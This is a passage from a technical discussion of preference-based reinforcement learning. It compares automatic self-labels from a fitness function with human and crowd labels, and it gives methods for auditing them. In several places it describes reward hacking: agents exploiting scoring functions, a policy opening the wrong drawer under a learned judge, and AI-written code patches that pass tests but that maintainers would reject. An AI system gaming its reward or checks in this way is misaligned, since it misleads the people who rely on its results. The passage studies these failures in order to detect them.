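The comparison favoured the scripted labels, because the game score both produced them and measured the result. A labeller who wants something other than points will do worse by that measure. But the contractors probably did not want a player that drops the ball on purpose either. Their labels were reasonable judgements of single clips but together produced a bad reward, much like the rewards that experts wrote for the hungry-thirsty world. Ibarz and colleagues had only one run with human labels and three with scripted ones, so the smaller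 differences mean little.

People also missed detail that the script caught. In Q\*bert, where a character covers tiles by hopping on them, people labelling short clips did not distinguish between covering one tile and two. This hardly mattered over longer stretches of play, where both reward models followed the score well.

### What a script overlooks

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared the labels as well as the policies. They watched pairs of three-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The clips showed an Ant robot navigating a maze, two robots that hop or walk, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. Each dataset needed 100 to 1,000 comparisons, which mostly took ten minutes or less. A script then labelled segments using the benchmark's reward.

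The script's labels often differed from people's on every task. In one pair of maze clips, people noticed which way the robot was heading, which the script did not account for. In another, the script's label favoured a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while a person chose the one still on its feet. On a walking task, the script did not account for a fall. These are all omissions, like the slammed door, and a hand-written F could easily have them too.

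The effect on training depended on the reward model. Unlike the standard model, the Preference Transformer can use earlier events in a segment and weight some moments more than others. The table shows average scores over eight runs. For the maze, hopping and walking tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The arm's score is its success rate.

| Task | Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
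|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Standard | 26.3 | 20.2 |
| Maze | Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Standard | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Standard | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| Robot arm | Preference Transformer | 77.6 | 74.7 |

With the standard model, results were 5 to 17 points lower with human labels than with script labels. With the Preference Transformer, the difference was at most 4 points in either direction. This is probably because the script adds up rewards as the standard model assumes, while people do not. They may instead judge by regret or by a single striking moment. Some of the apparent weakness of human labels therefore comes from a mismatch between the labels and the model that learns from them.

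Kim and colleagues were expert labellers who followed instructions written for each task, so their labels are probably better than most people's. They also scored the maze, hopping and walking policies by the benchmark's reward, which favours the script for the same reason as in Atari.

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) found a case where scripted labels gave worse results than human ones. They reused some of the human labels from Kim and colleagues and collected more by the same rules. Their method, which trains a policy to act more like the preferred segments than the dispreferred ones, did about equally well with human and scripted labels. So did the Preference Transformer with its usual learning algorithm. But when they paired the Preference Transformer with a different algorithm, performance fell sharply on scripted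 labels. An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. One weak combination is not much evidence, but it shows that neither kind of label is always easier to learn from.

They left out the maze because they had found a serious bug in its software, so the maze scores above may be less reliable than the others.

On one task, handling a pen with a simulated robot hand, the method also beat policies trained directly on the benchmark's reward. It averaged 75.7 with human labels, while two standard algorithms averaged 43.3 and 52.6 with the reward. The improvement seems to come from the training method rather than the human labels, because the Preference Transformer averaged only 48.0 when it used human labels with the better of those two algorithms.

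### Crowd workers

Labels from researchers may not resemble the labels a company would buy. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips. Each worker read a description of the task and five worked examples. The researchers mixed in expert-labelled pairs and discarded the work of anyone who did too badly on them. In a trial on one driving task, the examples and this filter raised the workers' agreement with experts to 98%.

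Yuan and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each with two kinds of reward model, on 24 datasets of simulated robot behaviour and averaged the results over three groups of tasks. Scripted labels scored higher than crowd labels in 11 of the 18 averages and lower in the other 7. With the most consistent algorithm, scripted labels scored higher in every average, but never by much more than 4 points.

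With another algorithm, results on the running, hopping and walking tasks varied widely. Scripted labels led by 74.8 to 51.9 with a standard reward model, but crowd labels led by 71.8 to 63.3 with a transformer. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the choice of reward model seems to have mattered at least as much as the source of the labels.

Crowd labels did better on five Atari games, though the lead was clear in only two. The average score in Q\*bert was 11,302 with crowd labels and 8,171 with scripted ones. In Breakout the averages were 33.5 and 3.0, the opposite of the 2018 result. The reversal may be because the 2018 agents learned by playing and could discover that dropping the ball was rewarded, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed set of recorded games. But a policy trained on the game's own score reached 79.9, and labels scripted from that same score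 should not produce a policy that averages only 3.0, so something else may have gone wrong.

The results for driving are more persuasive. The hand-written reward had eight terms, including progress, collisions, lane changes and time, and had been adjusted several times. The table shows how often the car succeeded.

| Scenario | Trained on the reward itself | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
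| Three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Aggressive traffic | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Success is a fairer measure than the benchmark's reward because the scripted labels were not based on success. Most of the advantage of crowd labels came from the left turn. In one example, the car trained on the reward failed to slow down and hit the vehicle in front, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped, waited, and completed the turn. The reward had eight terms and had been adjusted over several rounds, but it still did not reliably make the car wait.

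But a programmer using self-labels would not have to write those eight terms. The obvious F is whether the car arrived safely, which is close to the measure in the table. Yuan and colleagues did not test such labels.

### From scripted labels to self-labels

Scripted labels contain more information than self-labels on tasks with a dense reward, meaning one that changes at nearly every step. If one robot averages 3 m/s in a clip and another averages 2.9 m/s, the script labels the first as better. A threshold on the whole trajectory may put both robots' trajectories in the same buffer, in which case the program never compares them. Good results with scripted labels on running and walking therefore probably overstate how well self-labels would work on those tasks.

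The comparison is less clear on tasks with a sparse reward. In the maze, the benchmark's reward stays at zero until the robot is near the goal, so most pairs of short clips tie. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same thing in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where neither clip in a typical pair contained any points. Self-labels avoid these ties because every segment gets the outcome of its trajectory as its label, though many of the extra labels are meaningless.

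The maze examples from Kim and colleagues do not quite fit their description of the reward, which is zero almost everywhere. A script using that reward could not choose the robot closer to the goal unless that robot had nearly arrived, so the script in that example may have used a more detailed reward.

Reward density may matter less than this reasoning suggests. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, generated scripted labels from both dense and sparse rewards for three standard preference-learning methods and found similar performance. But those methods did poorly on several of the harder tasks even with 15,000 comparisons, which left little room for a difference to appear. The sparse labels also did not come from a threshold on whole trajectories.

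Hu and colleagues' main experiments also used a scripted teacher, so they don't show how self-labels compare with human labels. A direct test would have people and a thresholded F label the same trajectories, train one policy on each set of labels, and ask other people which policy they prefer.

### People and fitness functions in reward search

Hazra and colleagues ran a similar test with REvolve, but they used either human judgements or F to evaluate the policies trained on each candidate reward, not to label pairs for training. In the human version, ten evaluators per round each compared 20 pairs of videos, and the results determined which reward functions to keep. The automatic version used a hand-written F to make that selection.

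Each F was the kind of measure a competent programmer might write. For driving, it averaged scores for speed and for staying close to the route, and penalised collisions. For a running humanoid, it was the average forward speed, or zero if the robot fell within 1,000 steps. For a robot hand opening a door, it was 1 if the hand finished within 50 steps, falling to 0.5 at 400 steps, and zero if it failed.

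A new group of evaluators then compared the best policies from each version and its rivals. Hazra and colleagues turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, starting every policy at 1500. If two policies have a rating gap of D, the expected result for the higher-rated one, counting a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published ratings.

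| Task | Rating, people as judges | Rating, F as judge | Expected result for the human-guided policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 57% |
| Running humanoid | 1586 | 1514 | 60% |
| Opening a door | 1594 | 1524 | 60% |

People would therefore prefer the human-guided policy in about six out of ten comparisons. The gaps were wider when Hazra and colleagues ran both versions of Eureka, at 79 to 123 points, or a 61–67% preference for the human-guided policy.

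These advantages are modest and very uncertain. One win between two equally rated policies moves their ratings 32 points apart, so a 46-point gap could come from a few comparisons. The whole search also ran only twice, because each round took one or two days on 16 processors.

The human-guided policies also scored higher on F in all three tasks, even though only the automatic version selected for F. This is probably because the language model had more information to work with in the human version. Evaluators ticked boxes to mark what was good about a video and what needed work, and the model received these comments before revising a reward. In the automatic version, it received only statistics about the parts of the reward. The comments may have helped more than the evaluators' choices between videos, in which case the experiment is better evidence for detailed feedback than for human preferences.

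Yu and colleagues used simpler feedback. In ICPL, a language model writes six reward functions in each of five rounds, and a judge picks the best and worst of the resulting videos. The judge was either a volunteer or a program that used the task's score. The table also includes a baseline in which the language model wrote the same number of reward functions without feedback. Higher scores are better.

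| Task | No feedback | Program as judge | Volunteer as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

The volunteers' choices led to as much improvement as the program's on the quadcopter, about two thirds as much on Ant, a third as much with the Shadow hand, and less than a quarter as much on the other two tasks. The program was bound to do well because it chose by the same score that measured the outcome. The two versions also used different language models (GPT-4 with the program, GPT-4o with the volunteers), and for the Allegro hand the runs varied by more than the differences between columns.

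Yu and colleagues left four of their nine benchmark tasks out of the human trials. The language model could solve three of them without any feedback. In the fourth, a robot dog had to follow random commands, and people could not tell from a video whether it did. A program that reads the commands and the robot's speed can check this easily, so F gives better labels than people on that task.

The last task, by contrast, needed human judgement. A simulated humanoid had to jump "like a real human", which nobody knew how to score. The language model's rewards often led the robot to lift one leg and push off with the other. Both feet left the ground, so this hop would pass a simple success test. In the first round, the volunteer rejected it and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never took off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both knees, lowering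 its upper body and jumping.

The volunteer preferred the failed two-legged jump to the hop, but a self-label based on leaving the ground would have marked the hop as preferred. The volunteer judged where a movement might lead, which an outcome test cannot do. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback. Yu and colleagues did not run the search with a jump-height score in place of the volunteer's judgements, so the vote does not measure how much worse an automatic F would have done.

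Human labels also make it possible to train for qualities that have no formula. Yuan and colleagues had people compare clips of a walking robot on five attributes, including how human it looked, and trained a policy that could walk at different settings of each. They showed five evaluators three walks, with humanness set to low, medium and high. All five identified the most human-looking walk, and four identified the least human-looking one.

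### Code that passes its tests

When F is a test suite, the relevant human judges are the maintainers who decide what goes into a project. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of test results with maintainers' judgements. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a proposed change (a patch) solves it.

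Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and these three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers reviewed each patch much as they would in their normal work, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave a reason. To make some allowance for the models, METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to expect new tests.

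Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, though on average they rated them 90% of the way to acceptable. To adjust for the inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

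On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 34.9 points higher than the raw ones. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. There was weak evidence that the gap was growing, but the evidence disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

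The gap looks even larger when measured by the length of task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but an even chance of satisfying the maintainers only on problems that take about 8 minutes.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had measured correctness poorly. Better tests would catch many of these. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not cover, so catching them requires a different measure.

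The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem (3.7%). METR did not choose these patches at random, so this is a rough estimate.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The reviews were also not fully realistic, because the maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches.

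#### What this means for preference pairs

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how often self-labels would agree with a maintainer. Suppose half of passing patches and 4% of failing ones are acceptable, and a program pairs a passing patch with a failing one at random, so whether one is acceptable is independent of whether the other is.

| Passing patch | Failing patch | Share of pairs | The label that prefers the passing patch |
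|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Not acceptable | 48% | Matches the maintainer |
| Not acceptable | Not acceptable | 48% | Favours a patch the maintainer would reject |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | 2% | Ranks two patches the maintainer would accept |
| Not acceptable | Acceptable | 2% | Reverses the maintainer's verdict |

When the maintainer would accept exactly one of the two patches, the self-label is right 96% of the time. By that standard, self-labels are more consistent than the maintainers, who rejected almost a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

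These numbers are illustrative. Only the 50% is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, and the 4% is based on a single problem. Without the adjustment, about 34% of passing patches would be acceptable. Reversals would then rise to only about 3% of pairs, but the share of pairs with no acceptable patch would rise to 63%.

Treating the two patches in a pair as independent is also a simplification, because they usually come from the same problem, and an easy problem makes both more likely to be acceptable. This changes little, because a reversal requires an acceptable patch that failed the tests, and with these figures that limits reversals to at most 4% of pairs, however the two patches are related.

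The larger concern is that neither patch is acceptable in 48% of pairs. The label may still be useful for these pairs, since a patch that works but ignores the project's conventions is better than one that does not work. But training then treats a patch that the maintainer would send back as a success.

Self-labelling also never pairs two successes, so it leaves out the comparisons that would correct this. The maintainer would accept one patch and reject the other in half of randomly drawn pairs of passing patches (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), or somewhat fewer if both patches were for the same problem. Raising the threshold would not help, because both patches already pass every test.

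## Combining self-labels with human comparisons and auditing them

Human comparisons can teach a reward model what F leaves out, but they take time, so it matters which pairs people compare and when. A few comparisons can also show whether the self-labels are reliable.

### Starting with a teacher and finishing without one

Hu and colleagues change the source of the labels as training proceeds. They compare their method to school, where pupils first learn from a teacher and later check their own work against the answers. The reward model trains only on the teacher's comparisons in the first phase, and on both comparisons and self-labels in the second. Once the success buffer holds enough good trajectories, the teacher stops providing comparisons and the reward model trains on self-labels alone.

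The risk comes in the last phase, when the reward model can unlearn what the teacher taught it, as in the earlier example of the slammed door. The policy can also develop behaviour that the teacher never saw. Scoring the final policies with F, as Hu and colleagues did, would not reveal either problem.

Keeping the teacher's old comparisons in the training data reduces forgetting only if there are enough of them. In that example, a segment with a slam won 36% of the self-labelled pairs and lost 6%. Suppose every old comparison is between a slam and a quiet opening, and the teacher always preferred the quiet one. If these comparisons make up a share t of the training pairs, the slam wins 0.36(1 − t) of all pairs and loses 0.06(1 − t) + t. These are equal at t = 23%. Below that, the reward model still learns to reward slams. If only half of the teacher's comparisons involve a slam, the threshold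 rises to 38%.

Old comparisons don't help with new behaviour, so the teacher has to keep judging a few recent attempts. An easy way to test for forgetting is to hold back 100 of the teacher's comparisons and check from time to time whether the reward model still predicts them.

### Using F to find successes and people to rank them

Another option is to divide the labelling by type of pair. If a policy succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, F labels all 2,500 pairs with one success and one failure without human comparisons. It gives no label to the 1,225 pairs of successes, and people can compare some of those.

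Pairs of failures are a poorer use of a judge's time, because it is often unclear which is better. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two failed attempts to press a button, one of which got closer while the other moved more smoothly. The judge was a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and its choices matched a scripted teacher's only 58.2% of the time. Asking it twice with the order swapped, and discarding pairs where its answer changed, raised this to 64.8%.

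People who rank successes also need a way to reject both. If both attempts passed F by exploiting it, a forced choice would still mark one as preferred. If people answer "neither did the task", both attempts should move to the failure buffer, which corrects every later pair that includes them.

One reward model can learn from both self-labels and human comparisons, but the self-labels may outweigh the comparisons. Gong and colleagues avoid a similar problem with safety labels by treating them as a constraint. Their method scores each segment by how much more likely the trained policy is than the reference policy to take the segment's actions. Safe segments should score above the dataset average and unsafe ones below it. Training looks for the policy that best fits people's preferences while meeting this constraint. A multiplier sets the weight on safety and rises when the policy violates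 the constraint.

A programmer could use success labels in the same way, though Gong and colleagues did not test this. The policy would then be less able to sacrifice success for style, for example by moving gracefully but leaving the door shut.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

A small random sample of human labels can also correct a large set of cheap ones. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, developed such a method, DeDPO, for image generators. It calculates

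corrected loss = C_all + (H_checked − C_checked)

where C_all is the average loss on all pairs with cheap labels, and H_checked and C_checked are the average losses on the human-checked pairs with human and cheap labels.

Suppose a reward model has an average loss of 0.30 on 10,000 self-labelled pairs. People label a random 200 of these pairs. On those 200, the loss is 0.45 with the human labels and 0.31 with the self-labels. The corrected loss is 0.30 + (0.45 − 0.31) = 0.44, so the reward model fits people's preferences much worse than it fits the self-labels.

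The formula works because the 200 pairs are a random sample. On average, C_checked equals C_all, so the two cancel and leave the loss computed with human labels, however bad the cheap labels are. The cheap labels also help correct for the 200 pairs being slightly harder than the full set (0.31 against 0.30), which lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.44.

Only pairs whose two labels disagree contribute to the correction, and each contributes the reward gap d between its segments. With 22 disagreements in 200 pairs, an average gap of 1.27 would produce the correction of 0.14. Its 95% interval would then be about ±0.06, or wider if the gaps vary.

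#### Results on image generators

Pham and colleagues trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 5,000 pairs of images. They kept human labels for 1,250 pairs and had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, label the rest. On one dataset, the model's labels matched people's 83% of the time. The table shows the results on PickScore, an automatic measure that predicts which images people will like.

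| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 cheap, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 cheap, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

By this measure, the corrected labels did about as well as four times as many human labels, while the uncorrected labels added almost nothing. On a second dataset, where the uncorrected labels matched human labels 93% of the time, the correction made little difference.

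About 20 people also compared images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they slightly preferred the corrected version to the uncorrected one, choosing it in 54.1% of comparisons overall and 57.3% for visual quality. They slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected version, by 54.0% to 46.0%.

Worthless labels can still do harm after the correction. When Pham and colleagues flipped half of the cheap labels at random, the smaller model scored 21.65 with the correction, compared with 21.76 using the human labels alone.

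#### Using the correction with self-labels

The method needs self-labels that don't depend on the human labels used to correct them. A fixed F meets this condition unless the programmer chose the threshold by looking at the same 200 pairs. People also have to check a random sample of pairs. If some kinds of pair are more likely to be selected than others, each checked pair needs a weight of one divided by its probability of selection.

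With self-labels, it is safer to train the reward model on the ordinary loss and use the corrected loss only to measure it. In the example, each human label stands for 50 pairs, so where a person overrules a self-label of 1, the formula in effect replaces it with 1 − 50 = −49. With a label below zero, the loss has no minimum, and a flexible reward model can keep lowering it without limit by memorising the 22 disagreements. The convergence proof by Pham and colleagues rules this out by assuming a limit on the model's outputs. In their main experiments, each human label stood for only four pairs. They also tried 100 human labels in 5,000 pairs, the same ratio as in the example, and the corrected version still scored higher on PickScore than the uncorrected one. But they trained image generators directly, not reward models, and their cheap labels did not come from a fitness function.

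### Learned judges of success

If nobody can write F, a trained model can classify each attempt as a success or failure, as Hu and colleagues suggest. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of HIL-SERL, a robot training system that fits a success classifier to examples and adds new examples to correct the classifier's errors.

General vision-language models need no new examples, but they make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. Judges did well when they only had to see which object moved. On assembly tasks, where success depended on precise contact between parts, none exceeded 0.60, and guessing would give 0.50. In the reasoning that the paper examined, judges tended to favour success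 when the evidence was unclear, and more reasoning did not help. Cropping the video to the part that mattered raised the best score by about two points.

Some judges instead mislabel successes more often than failures. *OSCAR* (2026) compares a vision-language judge with human labels on 100 robot clips, half of them successes. The judge recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes.

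The damage to the buffers depends on how often the policy succeeds. The table compares a judge that correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures with one that has the error rates from *OSCAR*.

| Policy's true success rate | Failures in the success buffer (77% judge) | Successes in the failure buffer (77% judge) | Failures in the success buffer (*OSCAR* judge) | Successes in the failure buffer (*OSCAR* judge) |
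|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 3% | 58% | 4% |
| 50% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 73% | 2% | 77% |

When the policy is weak, most trajectories labelled as successes are actually failures, and when it is strong, most of those labelled as failures are actually successes. Accuracy measured on a balanced test set does not reveal either problem.

Learned judges also miss the kind of thing that a hand-written F leaves out. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human rankings of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52–62% on tasks with tools. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to a shortage of failures in the training data, and found that giving one of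 the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people.

*RoboReward* (2026) describes simpler mistakes by a judge that gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to go on. A program that reads the drawer's position would not make the first mistake.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and are more positive about using them on finished attempts. The best judges ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter data, which is roughly what sorting attempts into buffers requires. Their step-by-step scores were less reliable, and no judge indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment. Liang and colleagues also warn that a judge must be more accurate when a policy trains against it than when it only filters data.

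#### A judge that passes the usual checks

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a judge can fail in training. A simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers, and a learned reward model, Robometer, scored its attempts. Training on its scores raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but also raised the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own record of the task raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

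Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. It had looked accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to spot.

Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above doing nothing, so it became more common even though success scored just as high. This problem can be tested for using only attempts from the untrained policy, by grouping them by type of failure and looking for a bad type with an unusually high average score. On a block-stacking task, the test correctly predicted which of three layouts would go wrong. Stacking the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that layout and did not increase in the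 others.

### How to audit self-labels

An audit compares self-labels with the choices of people who have not seen those labels. It works whether the labels come from a hand-written fitness function F or a learned judge.

1. Draw recent attempts from the current policy at random. Make 200 pairs of a success and a failure, and 100 pairs of successes, using each attempt only once.
2. Hide the scores and self-labels, and shuffle which attempt comes first.
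3. Ask people which attempt is better, allowing ties, and whether each attempt did the task.
4. Have a second person judge some of the same pairs independently.
5. Compare the answers with the self-labels and with the reward model's predictions, separately for each kind of pair.

The reward model needs its own check because the policy trains on its output. The reward model can rank a pair wrongly even when the self-label is right.

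If people agree with the self-labels on 178 of 200 pairs, agreement is 89%. The 95% interval is about 4 points either side:

1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 200) = 0.043

With 50 pairs it would be about 9 points, and with 800 about 2. The formula assumes independent pairs, so each attempt should appear only once. Two hundred pairs made from 30 attempts would give a much less certain answer. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues recorded for short clips, 200 pairs take 10 to 17 minutes, though comparing whole attempts takes longer.

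#### What to compare the result with

It is hard to interpret 89% agreement between F and human labels without knowing how often people agree with each other. Suppose two people agree on 85% of the pairs. If they make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each is right about 92% of the time. Even a perfect F would then match one person on only about 92% of pairs, and an F that matches on 89% would be right about 97% of the time. But people can make the same mistake, as they did with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object, and their agreement then makes them look more reliable than they are.

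The two kinds of pair need separate agreement figures because an average can hide low agreement on one kind. A graded F might agree with people on 98% of pairs with one success and one failure, but on only 80% of pairs with two successes. With equal numbers of each, the average is again 89%.

A binary F doesn't rank successes. When comparing two successful attempts, it helps to measure how often people prefer one and how often a second person makes the same choice. If people call most of these pairs ties, F probably leaves out little that they care about. If they agree on a winner in most pairs, self-labels are missing information that people could supply.

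The audit should also count failures by type, as the drawer experiment shows. Detecting rare exploits takes a larger sample. If people review 300 passing attempts and find no exploit, the true rate is probably below 1%, but exploits could still be common enough to spread in later training.

### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

An audit measures agreement between F and the human labellers on the policy's current behaviour. Training changes that behaviour, so agreement can change even if F and the labellers stay the same.

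In the earlier example of a spreading exploit, the share of attempts passing F that were honest fell from 96% at the start to 28% after six rounds. An audit before training would have found little wrong. An audit after the first round would have found about eight exploits in every 100 passing attempts, rising to about 25 after the third.

Agreement can also improve. When Tu and colleagues added better trajectories written by the language model to the reward model's training data, the policy improved and the judge's agreement with the scripted teacher rose from 64.8% to 72.3%. Agreement rose because the pairs were easier to compare, not because the judge had improved.

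It therefore makes sense to schedule audits by how much the policy has changed, with a new audit after a jump in the score, a change of strategy, or any other warning sign of exploitation. Regular small audits are still necessary, because an exploit can spread for several rounds while F rises steadily.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Simple agreement counts only the pairs that F labels, so a threshold that labels very few pairs can still score 100%. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure that takes ties into account, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

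(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Their example compares a successful drive, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The reward is 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, so the gamble averages 4 and ranks above parking. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five of the six pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

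The coefficient also works for a fitness function. Here it is for the six door attempts and the person's ranking from earlier.

| Labels from | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by F | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The angle itself | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Threshold of 80° | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.58 |
| Threshold of 65° | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Threshold of 60° | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Threshold of 50° | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0.73 |

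The thresholds of 80° and 50° both produce only correct labels, but the coefficient is higher at 50° because more pairs get one.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry-thirsty world. Practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. They also found the work less demanding with the coefficient. However, the study took its "expert" ranking from the task's own metric, so the results show that the coefficient helps people match a known standard, not that it helps them match a person's wishes.

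A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Eleven practitioners then tuned the reward's eight weights to fit those choices. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time with rewards from the six people who saw the alignment coefficient, and 20% with rewards from the five who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and results varied widely within them.

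In the 2025 study, 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. The trajectories have to show varied behaviour, so they came from partly trained agents with different rewards. A set like this is good for choosing F before training, but it can't replace an audit of the current policy, which may do things that none of the 12 trajectories show.

The later paper also turns the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC, which limits how much one badly wrong label can affect the reward model. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit, label errors don't change the best reward as long as every pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. Self-labels can break that condition. With a threshold of 65°, for example, they always rank the slammed door above the gentler opening of 62°.

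Human comparisons can also select F from a set of candidates. In *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), several language models write scoring functions for a robot, an expert compares a few pairs of segments, and the program keeps the functions that agree with the expert. It measures agreement by cosine similarity, with preferences written as 0 or 1, which can mislead. If the expert's answers are 1, 1, 0, 0, a function that always outputs 1 scores 0.71 despite being right half the time. It would score 0 if the preferences were written as −1 and 1.

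### When to use self-labels

Self-labels can replace human comparisons if they agree with people's choices between successes and failures about as often as people agree with each other, and if people see little difference between successes. The two sets of pairs in the audit test these conditions. The agent must also be unable to alter the measurement, which programmers can check by trying to tamper with it from inside the agent's environment. Even when all three conditions hold, the audits must continue throughout training.

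If people consistently prefer some successes to others, self-labels can only supplement their judgements. F can still separate successes from failures while people rank the successes. Code that passes its tests seems to be such a case, since the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of it. If the audit also finds errors in comparisons of successes with failures, people can label a random sample to measure how much those errors matter. In the example, the correction of 0.14 was much larger than its margin of error of 0.06, so relying on the self-labels alone would have been a mistake.

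Self-labels should not be used if people reject many of the labelled successes and neither a new threshold nor an added veto fixes this on fresh pairs. Training should stop if repeated audits find exploits in a growing share of passing attempts, at least until someone repairs F and re-sorts the buffers. If people rarely agree on which attempts succeeded, the audit cannot show whether F is right until they agree on what the task is.
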